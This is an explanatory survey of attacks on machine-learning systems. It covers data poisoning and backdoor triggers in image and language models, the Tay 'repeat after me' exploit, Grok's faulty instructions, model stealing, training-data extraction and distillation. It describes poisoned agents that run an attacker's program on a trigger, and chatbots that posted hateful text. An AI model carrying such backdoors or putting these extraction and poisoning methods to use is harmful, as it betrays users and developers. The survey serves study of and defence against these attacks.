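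Even 0.04% is 240,000 pictures, so the rarity of each concept can't fully explain why a small number of poisoned pictures would be enough. Shan and his co-authors also argue that ordinary pictures of a dragon, for example, vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out. An attacker can design poisoned pictures that all push the model the same way, much as coordinated changes to pixels fool a classifier when random noise does not.

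A crude version of the attack pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Corrupting the concept "dog" this way takes 500 to 1,000 pairs, which a person or a filter can easily spot. The Nightshade tool changes pictures in ways people can hardly see, so each one still matches its caption but resembles something else to the model. With 50 of these pictures, an attacker had a high chance of making SDXL, then the newest Stable Diffusion model, draw a cow whenever someone asked for a car. The damage also spread to related concepts, so poisoning "fantasy art" affected "dragon". After 250 attacks on different concepts, SDXL could no longer produce meaningful images.

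Shan and colleagues offered the tool to artists and publishers as a deterrent against companies that ignore requests not to copy their work. Using it is still an attack on a company's model, but it harms only companies that copy the pictures.

It is less clear how well Nightshade works against a commercial developer. Its designers reported that it withstood several known defences, but the attacker in their experiments could reliably add pictures to the training data. An artist who posts a picture online cannot be sure that a developer will train on it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who use Nightshade or hope to spoil future chatbots with misleading text, and notes that AI companies filter and review their data before training. According to the article, specialised systems in hospitals and banks may be easier targets because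 they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to describe the poison needed to attack a language model as a share of its training text, such as 0.1%. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so larger models would be harder to poison if the required share stayed the same. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and repeated each test three times.

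Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and her co-authors measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, and by the end of training the increase was over 200.

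The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's. The table compares those 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the text.

| Model | Training text | Documents in 0.1% of the text | Documents that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | About 7,100 | 250 |
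| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | About 155,000 | 250 |

Because attackers need a constant number of poisoned documents, their work stays the same for larger models, while developers collect text from more places where an attacker could plant it. If attackers needed a constant share of the training data instead, they would have to write about 20 times as many documents for the larger model. Souly and her co-authors suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the extra clean text. Another likely reason is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so that text doesn't teach the model to ignore it.

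They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a model into an assistant. They taught the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples they needed changed little when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The number 250 applies to a simple behaviour, writing gibberish, in fairly small models. A backdoor more useful to an attacker might take more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that developers carry out before releasing a model. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the effect slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean text.

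The share still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text containing various shares of random poison and measured their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Activists who want to ruin a chatbot for everyone would therefore have to produce more bad text as datasets grow, while someone planting a simple backdoor might not.

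### From a web page to a finished model

Posting 250 documents online doesn't put 250 documents into a model's training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many comments on public web pages would get that far. They simulated the comments on stored copies of pages, then processed the pages with the software behind an open training dataset. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages, 71.9% of the added comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering:

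0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who chose pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 comments into the data. Graf and her co-authors estimated between 100,000 and 1 million, which they thought automated commenting could manage. Most of the failures would be on pages that have no comments. On pages that do, about 4% of comments would survive. But the comparison with Souly's 250 documents is loose. Graf's comments averaged only 37.5 words, and she found that having a language model rewrite training text, an increasingly common practice, removed gibberish attacks. Companies may also filter their data more strictly than the open dataset's makers did.

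Graf and her co-authors also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept more of its bias, with a difference of 18.6 points before fine-tuning and 7.4 after.

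Hu, Hu and colleagues found the opposite effect of size in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train three models, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The trigger was an ordinary-looking type of file path, which made the agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. The attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts with the smallest model (600 million parameters) and 92.7% with the largest (4 billion). Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on tests of ability.

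These success rates are high partly because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command even once. Their results may disagree with those of Graf and colleagues because clean fine-tuning teaches a model to give balanced answers in general, which weakens a bias towards one company, but its data contains nothing about a secret trigger.

The agent experiment also shows that 250 documents will not be enough for every backdoor. The 0.1% share came to about 500,000 documents. With a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the attack succeeded on 20% of prompts at that share, but on only 1.4% in a single run with 2,500 documents. Hu and colleagues doubt that developers can filter out all such poison, because it can look like ordinary technical writing. They recommend checking an agent's commands before execution and limiting what the agent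 can do, which helps whatever the trigger is.

There is much less evidence of real attacks than of successful experiments. Security companies have recently warned about memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants a false fact or instruction in the notes that an AI assistant keeps between conversations. The assistant may act on it weeks later. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that mainly researchers have demonstrated this so far. Memory poisoning is closer to a long-lasting prompt injection than to the poisoning of training data, because the model itself doesn't change. Tay, in 2016, may not have been a case of training-data poisoning either, since a chatbot can repeat what users type without learning from it.

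## The Tay incident of 2016

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it posted racist and sexist messages on Twitter. Writers on AI security often cite Tay as an example of data poisoning outside the laboratory. The evidence for this is thin, because users dictated many of the worst messages word for word, and there is no public proof that Tay learned anything from them.

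### Sixteen hours online

Tay imitated the way a 19-year-old American might write online, and Microsoft aimed it at people aged 18 to 24 in the US. They could talk to it on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe, or send it photos to comment on. Microsoft called Tay an experiment in "conversational understanding". The company built it from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*.

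Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, apparently without a major incident. This gave Microsoft reason to be confident about Tay, but XiaoIce worked on heavily censored networks, so its record was a poor guide to what would happen on Twitter.

Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for baiting people, started a thread about Tay at about 11 a.m. on the first day. For nearly six hours they tried to provoke it, and got little more than some funny replies. At about 4:50 p.m., someone found that Tay would post whatever a user wrote after the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later instructions appeared on 4chan.

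Tay signed off just after midnight. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute, Vincent (2016) reported in The Verge. The tweets included support for Nazis, sexual comments, and insults aimed at women and black people (AFP, *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot*, 2016). Microsoft deleted the offensive tweets, but many survived as screenshots.

On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised. He blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability he did not specify, and admitted a "critical oversight" in preparing for the attack. He promised that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users.

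Tay returned on 30 March, when Microsoft put it online by mistake during a test. It tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, tweeting several times a second that people were too fast and should take a rest. These tweets reached more than 200,000 followers before Microsoft took Tay down again. This second failure looks like an accident rather than an attack.

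### Messages that users dictated

In the "repeat after me" trick, a user typed that phrase, and Tay replied that it would do its best. The user then typed an offensive statement, and Tay posted it. A screenshot of only the last tweet made the statement look like Tay's own opinion. ELIZA's users had also typed commands and conversation in the same place, but the program's output was not published under a company's name.

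flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), by the security specialist Davi Ottenheimer, argues that nearly all the offensive tweets came about this way. Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation was almost always the cause. He shared only a small sample, which he described as non-random, so readers cannot check the proportion. Vincent also searched Tay's tweets and reached a weaker conclusion, that "many" of the nastiest ones were copies of what users had typed.

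It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built the command into Tay on purpose. Thomas (2016), in *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun*, suggested that the command came from ALICE, a free chatbot that works from hand-written rules. He found a version of ALICE's rules that covered both "repeat after me" and "repeat this", and inferred that Microsoft had used these rules or similar ones and failed to remove the dangerous ones. The match is not very close, because under those rules the program answered "repeat after me" by telling the user to stop playing word games, and only "repeat this" made it repeat anything. Thomas at first assumed that Tay also stored the dictated text and reused it in other conversations, but he withdrew this claim after looking for examples and finding none.

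### Replies that nobody dictated

Tay generated other offensive replies itself. During an ordinary conversation, a user asked whether a British comedian was an atheist, and Tay answered with a garbled sentence that connected him to Hitler. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay denied it. It insulted a transgender celebrity in one tweet and praised her in another. Within 15 hours it had both condemned feminism and professed to love it. Vincent thought some of the abuse seemed to be "sinking in", but saw no coherent ideology in Tay's tweets.

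Users did not dictate these replies, but that does not show that users had taught Tay to write them. A program that learns from public text before its release can pick up offensive associations there. It can also give an offensive answer without having read anything offensive. For example, a stock phrase that would be a harmless reply to a question about a rumour becomes Holocaust denial when the question is about the Holocaust. New America's account discusses Tay's reply about the Holocaust as an example of how little Tay's pattern-matching had in common with human understanding.

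The best evidence that Tay learned from its users comes from Microsoft. Walker (2016) reported in Reason that a Microsoft developer told BuzzFeed on launch day that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it. After the trouble began, the company said that Tay was giving some inappropriate responses "as it learns". These statements make it likely that Microsoft designed Tay to learn from conversations, but they don't show how quickly it learned or whether abusive users' messages could have affected its replies to other people on the same day.

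MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems, lists the case as "Tay Poisoning" and treats it as established that Tay used its conversations as training data. It says that attackers skewed this data by repeatedly sending racist language and using "repeat after me", and that Tay then repeated such language, unprompted, to innocent users. The entry cites Microsoft's apology, a magazine article and two other databases, but no logs or tests of Tay itself.

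Two kinds of evidence would settle whether Tay learned from the abuse: a distinctive phrase that abusers typed and Tay later used, unprompted, with someone else, and Tay's answers to the same questions before and after the abuse. When another programmer's chatbot turned racist within a day or two of going online, the programmer read the logs and traced the cause to one particularly vitriolic user. Microsoft has not published comparable records for Tay.

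Parroting is therefore well documented, while poisoning is a plausible but unproven explanation for some of the remaining tweets. The two require different defenses. Microsoft could have stopped the parroting by removing one command, but to stop poisoning, it would have had to check what users wrote before Tay learned from it. Ottenheimer called the command a "backdoor", which is misleading in a history of machine learning because he was using the word loosely for an unprotected feature.

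### Earlier warnings

People had abused chatbots before Tay, and Jabberwacky's designers were already filtering obscenity out of what it learned more than ten years earlier. Several later incidents were more similar to what happened to Tay.

An IBM researcher gave Watson, the company's quiz-playing system, the contents of Urban Dictionary, a website where the public defines slang, to help it understand informal speech. Watson started to swear in its answers, so the team removed the dictionary and added a filter. Nobody had tried to corrupt Watson, but the accident showed that a system can learn language from public text without learning when to use it.

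SimSimi, a Korean chatbot launched in 2002, let users teach it how to respond. Thailand banned it in 2012 after users taught it to swear and to criticise leading politicians. SimSimi is a much clearer case than Tay of users changing what a chatbot says to other people, because teaching it was an advertised feature.

In 2014, the programmer Anthony Garvan ran an online game called Bot or Not?, in which players chatted and then guessed whether they had been talking to a person or a program. The program learned from what players typed and became racist. Garvan described this publicly only after Tay had failed, so Microsoft could not easily have known about it.

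About a year before Tay's launch, a Coca-Cola campaign failed publicly on the same network, Twitter. In early 2015 the company ran an automated account that rearranged the text of unpleasant tweets into cheerful pictures. The website Gawker set up a bot that fed it lines from *Mein Kampf*, and Coca-Cola's account published them until the company suspended the campaign. The account did not learn anything, but like Tay's "repeat after me" command, it let strangers choose words that a company would then publish.

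### Attack, bad design or mirror

Microsoft presented the incident as an attack. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The posts on 4chan support this. Users shared a method for making Tay embarrass its operator and deliberately used it, which counts as an attack whether or not Tay learned from it.

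Critics replied that Microsoft should have expected the attack. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) cites two of them. Azeem Azhar, a technology writer, thought that a list of banned terms and some moderation would have helped. Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom Tay had insulted, argued that designers who do not ask how someone could use their product to hurt people have failed at their job. Thomas blamed poor testing.

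Microsoft had taken some precautions. Tay gave safe, prepared answers about certain subjects, such as Eric Garner, a black man killed by New York police in 2014. It also had a standard reply rejecting Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry. So Microsoft had foreseen that people would try to draw Tay into political arguments. But it had left in a command that let users supply the text of Tay's tweets, and Tay tweeted too fast, at 100 tweets a minute, for staff to read each tweet before it appeared.

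Many journalists saw Tay as a mirror of its users. The BBC's *Tay* attributed the bot's opinions to "nurture, not nature" and said they confirmed that people online can be cruel. In *Leith on life*, Leith (2016) joked that 12 hours on social media were enough to produce an antisemite and conspiracy theorist, and argued that Microsoft owed it to the world to put Tay back online.

The mirror is the weakest of these explanations. If a user dictated a tweet, it reflects that user rather than Twitter's users in general. Even if Tay learned from its conversations, a group trying to corrupt it would have had influence far out of proportion to its size. The other two explanations are compatible, since most successful attacks depend on a weakness that the designers could have fixed. Lili Cheng, who directed the Microsoft group behind Tay, later accepted much of the criticism. In a remark quoted in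 Women of IxD's *Lili Cheng*, she concluded that designers need to think more about the people who use bots.

The disagreement continues in reference works. MITRE names 4chan users as the actors. An automatic classification in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* lists AI as the main cause and the harm as unintentional.

### Was Tay a turning point?

Security writers often treat Tay as a starting point. Colwell's *A Brief Introduction To AI Data Poisoning* has a heading saying that Tay "Introduced The World To Data Poisoning". O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a chapter in a handbook on language model security, uses Tay to show that ChatGPT's problems are not new. The accuracy of the claim depends on whether it is about research, the press or Microsoft.

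Tay did not start research on poisoning, which had been under way for about ten years, and it gave researchers no new method or data. Biggio and Roli cite it in their 2017 review to argue that poisoning is more than an academic exercise. They state as fact that users had poisoned Tay, as does *Decoding the Black Box* (2025), which attributes the incident to missing safeguards against data poisoning. Tay seems mainly to have given the literature a memorable but not very secure example of poisoning.

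In 2023, researchers took up the problem that Tay had made famous, testing attacks on chatbots that their operators retrain on conversations with users. Automated accounts run by language models could make such a chatbot abusive, either generally or only when someone brought up a chosen subject such as religion. These experiments show that what MITRE describes is possible, but not that it happened in 2016.

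The claim is much stronger for press coverage. The AI Incident Database holds 28 reports about Tay, 21 of them from 2016. The other seven, from 2017 to 2020, include a list of alarming AI failures, a list of the worst chatbots and a long article about bias. The database collects submitted articles and is not a sample of the press, but it shows how Tay became a stock example after it was no longer news. Watson's swearing and Garvan's game never became nearly as well known. The early headlines also established the popular version of the story, in which trolls "taught" the chatbot to be racist, before anyone had examined how the tweets came about.

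The evidence of Tay's influence on Microsoft comes mostly from the company's own executives. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said that Tay had greatly influenced the company's approach to AI, and in 2019 Diana Kelley, a senior security official at Microsoft, said that it had been important to what her colleagues learned. Tay did not change the company's direction, however. According to a profile of Cheng republished by Microsoft, Tay failed only days before Nadella was due to present "conversation as a platform", a plan to build chatbots into many services. He presented it anyway, a few hours after Tay's second failure.

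### Zo, BlenderBot 3 and Grok

The clearest change in practice was Zo, the chatbot that Microsoft released to replace Tay in December 2016. The company first offered it on Kik, away from the public feed where Tay's replies had spread, and made it avoid politics, which Quartz thought went too far. The Hustle's *Why, though?* recounts that Zo refused to discuss the Middle East even with a user who said they lived there. Even so, Zo volunteered a hostile opinion of the Quran to a BuzzFeed reporter. Blocking subjects is a crude remedy because it can reject innocent questions that contain a forbidden word and miss offensive answers that contain none.

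Meta, the owner of Facebook, opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the US in August 2022. Like Microsoft with Tay, it wanted to use people's conversations to improve the system, but it collected them for later training and worked on methods for recognising users who were trying to mislead the bot. It warned users that the bot might be offensive and made them agree not to provoke it deliberately. Within days, reporters had got it to repeat antisemitic stereotypes and the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Users had hardly had time to teach it these ideas, so it more likely picked them up from its original training data or from the web pages it searched for answers.

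Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online and reported that users had flagged 0.11% of its messages as inappropriate. That figure may be too low because it includes only the messages users noticed and reported. Even rare failures cause trouble at scale. At the same rate, Tay's 96,000 tweets would have included about 100 offensive ones, enough for many news stories.

The closest parallel to Tay came on 8 July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X (formerly Twitter), praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks in replies to users. Musk said that it had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. Four days later, xAI apologised and said that an update to the software around the language model had restored old instructions for 16 hours, about as long as Tay's first appearance. The instructions told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, and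 to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said that this led Grok to echo extremist posts instead of refusing to go along with them.

If that explanation is right, nobody poisoned Grok, because its parameters did not change. The users who baited it were exploiting instructions xAI had written, much as 4chan's users had exploited a command Microsoft had left in Tay. Outsiders could not rerun the faulty version to check xAI's explanation, and the company had an interest in blaming the instructions rather than the model. But it published the lines it held responsible and said it had removed them, whereas Microsoft never identified the vulnerability in Tay.

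## Copying models and recovering their training data

Companies usually keep a model's parameters and training data secret, as Microsoft did with Tay's. But anyone who can query a model learns something about both, because the training data shaped the parameters and the parameters determine the answers. How much they learn depends on the form of the answer. A filter that replies only "spam" or "legitimate" reveals at most one bit of information per query. A confidence score with six decimal places can take about a million values, so it can reveal up to 20 bits.

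### Finding a cheap disguise

Searching for good words is one case of a more general problem, which Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The attacker only has to find an input that the classifier accepts and that is as close as possible to the one they wanted to send. This does not require a copy of the classifier.

An attacker can estimate the relative weights of a linear classifier with numeric features by varying the features one at a time and noting where the answer changes. This doesn't work when each feature is the presence or absence of a word. Lowd and Meek proved that finding even the sign of every weight can be impractically hard in that case, so their method for spam doesn't use the weights.

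The attacker starts with a legitimate message that the filter accepts and treats it as the spam message with many changes. The attacker undoes every change that isn't needed to get past the filter, then looks for pairs of changes that a single new change can replace. When neither step works anymore, the message contains at most twice as many changes as the best possible disguise. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would do more to get the message past the filter than some pair in the current message, and the search would have found that swap.

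Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, using the same kinds of filter as in their good-word study. With 1,000 common words to choose from, the typical attack on the naive Bayes filter changed 34 words and took about 25,000 test messages. Against the maximum entropy filter, it changed 12 words and took about 10,000. More than half the attacks made at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible, and none made over 50% more. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy in which the attack could not begin because no word in the body of the two starting messages changed the filter's decision. A real spammer could try again with a different pair of messages.

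### Solving for the weights

Copying an entire model can take far fewer queries than that if the model reports its confidence. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed this for online services that trained models for customers and answered queries through an API, an interface for other software. Their simplest case was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability:

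p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here w·x is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, and β is a constant. Anyone who sees p can reverse the conversion:

log [p / (1 − p)] = w·x + β

The attacker chose x and can calculate the left-hand side from the model's answer, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with d features has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all.

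Suppose a model has two features and gives these answers:

| Query | Confidence | log [p / (1 − p)] | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | β = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 1.99 | w₁ + β = 1.99 |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | −0.99 | w₂ + β = −0.99 |

The constant is 0 and the weights are about 2 and −1. The attacker can now calculate, without querying the model, that it would give (1, 1) a confidence of about 0.73. The small errors come from rounding, and the real services gave more decimal places. The queries also have to be different enough from each other, since querying only (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would reveal nothing about the second weight.

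The number of queries needed to copy a model doesn't depend on how much data it was trained on. A customer could therefore have a service train a model on an enormous dataset, copy the model with a few queries and stop paying. The two-class logistic regression models that Tramèr and colleagues tested took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices.

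They also tried attacks on the live services of Amazon and BigML. The targets were models they had trained in their own accounts, so they took nothing from other customers. Every copy matched the original on all the inputs they tested.

| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
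| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | A survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

A decision tree sorts inputs by applying a series of tests to their features, so there is no equation to solve. Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence score as an identifier for the path an input had taken through the tree. They changed one feature at a time and noted when the score changed, which revealed the tests.

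The obvious defence is to return only the label, without scores. Attacks that used only labels, one of which built on Lowd and Meek's method, still produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. The extra queries are a useful obstacle where a service charges for each query or limits their number.

Someone who has copied a model can use it for free, or practise evasion attacks on the copy and rely on them transferring to the original. The copy can also help expose the people whose data was used to train the original.

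### Faces and hospital records

In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct what it has learned about a category. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, attacked a face recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. The attacker knows a person's name and looks for the image x that the model most confidently gives that name:

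x* = argmax f_name(x)

The search adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the model's confidence, and it produced blurred but recognisable faces. It works best for an attacker who has the parameters. Tramèr and colleagues reported that recovering one face through queries alone took about 20,600 queries, so all 40 would have taken about 800,000. They instead copied the model with 41,216 queries, about a twentieth as many, and ran the search on the copy. The faces looked the same as those from the original model.

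The result is the image that the model scores as most typical of a label, not a photograph from the training data. It exposes somebody only because each label in this model belonged to one person. The same search on the label "cat" would produce something like a generic cat and harm no one's privacy.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The answer can be sensitive, for example if a hospital trained the model only on patients with a certain disease. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, relied on the tendency of models to be more confident about examples they were trained on. Because an attacker doesn't know how large this difference is for a given model, they trained "shadow models" on similar data, so that they knew which records were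 in each shadow model's training set. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the shadow models' answers on those records from their answers on new ones, and applied it to the target model's answers.

They tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on shopping records sorted into 100 classes. Half of the records they asked about had been in the training data, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The attack had a median accuracy of 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's. With hospital discharge records from Texas, its accuracy was above 70% for many classes of patient.

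Google's shopping model was easy to attack because it had overfitted, meaning it had learned details of its training examples that didn't apply to new ones. It classified almost all its training records correctly, but only about two-thirds of new ones. When Shokri and colleagues sorted the shopping records into just two classes, the model did nearly as well on new records as on old ones, and the attack was hardly better than guessing.

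### Text that language models memorise

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text, so it is unsurprising if it memorises some of that text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested how much text they could recover from GPT-2, whose training data OpenAI had collected from web pages. They had the model write 600,000 passages, then looked for those it had probably memorised.

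Repetitive text has low perplexity whether or not a model has memorised it, so the researchers compared GPT-2's perplexity with other measures of how predictable a passage was, such as a smaller model's perplexity or how much compression software could shrink the text. If GPT-2's perplexity was much lower than these measures suggested, the passage was probably in its training data. The researchers selected 1,800 passages this way, checked them by searching the web and with OpenAI's help, and found that 604 came from the training data. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses, and some of the memorised text had appeared in only one training document.

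This method recovered little from ChatGPT, because OpenAI had trained it to answer as an assistant rather than continue a text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got round this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After many repetitions it often drifted into other text, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200 in queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. OpenAI had not published the training data, so they counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched their own ten terabytes or so of web text. The true number may have been higher. They told OpenAI about the attack 90 days before publishing it.

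When a model reproduces a long passage verbatim, that is strong evidence that it was trained on the text. Membership tests on large language models are much less reliable. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tried five such tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters and public training data. In most settings, the tests barely beat guessing. Large language models are trained on most of their text only about once, so they overfit it less than Google's model overfit its shopping records. It can also be unclear what counts as a new text, because articles outside the training data share many phrases with articles in it.

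Some earlier tests had seemed to work because they compared text from before a model's training with text written afterwards. The two differ in dates and topics, so a test can tell them apart without any information about the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) demonstrated this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, where simple methods that didn't use the model outperformed the published attacks.

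Hayes and colleagues returned to shadow models in 2025, training many of them on language data, which took a lot of computing power. Their attack beat guessing on models with up to about a billion parameters. But in realistic conditions, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would have picked the right one less than 70% of the time, so an author who suspects a company of training on a book would need better evidence.

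### One layer of a commercial model

The equation-solving attack needed at least one query per parameter for small neural networks, which makes it impractical against a model with billions of parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer instead of the whole model.

Before choosing the next token, a language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary:

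z = W · g

Here g is the model's internal state, perhaps 2,048 numbers, and W is the final layer, a table of parameters that turns them into tens of thousands of logits. Although z is long, it can vary in only 2,048 independent ways. If an attacker collects the logits for many random prompts, every set of logits after the 2,048th is a weighted combination of earlier sets. The number of independent sets is therefore the model's width, the length of g. The same calculation gives W, apart from a transformation that can't be determined from the logits. In tests on six open models of known width, the count was within one of the correct width for five of them.

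No commercial service returned all the logits, but OpenAI's API showed probabilities for the most likely tokens and let customers raise the logits of tokens they chose. An attacker could boost a few unlikely tokens until they appeared in the list, subtract the boost to find their original logits, and repeat this for the rest of the vocabulary.

Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed that it worked. Both OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The final layer is a small part of the model and cannot produce text by itself. The attack mattered mainly because nobody had previously extracted exact parameters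 from a commercial language model.

### Training on a rival's answers

A competitor can imitate another company's model without access to its parameters by training its own model to give similar answers. This technique is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes how researchers imitated commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. They sent text to OpenAI's and Cohere's services and trained their own models on the lists that came back.

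OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models in early 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model had startled the industry. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter of 12 February 2026 to a US congressional committee. It wrote that Chinese companies were getting around its restrictions through third-party routing services and networks of unauthorised resellers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

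Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collected most of the September report's totals.

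| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reported in February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reported in February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported in February 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
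| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |

The periods differ too much for a ranking. Anthropic had also told US lawmakers in June that Alibaba's operators held 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That count partly overlaps with the later figure.

Much of the effort went into getting Claude's reasoning, since a worked solution teaches a model more than an answer alone. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning first. Anthropic's API protects the full reasoning by returning a coded reference to it. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, started new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

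Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly sent its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented the replies as coming from its Kimi model. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests included companies' internal code and working passwords, so the customers' secrets went to a company they had not chosen to deal with.

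Anthropic based its accusations on internet addresses, request data and technical infrastructure, and traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. It published totals and descriptions but not the logs, so outsiders cannot check the accusations. It also has a commercial interest in the matter, and supports export controls on chips, citing distillation as a reason.

The US government backed the accusations on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies and called distillation the core of their AI development. They wrote that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months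 after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they did not say so. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a rival's model improved.

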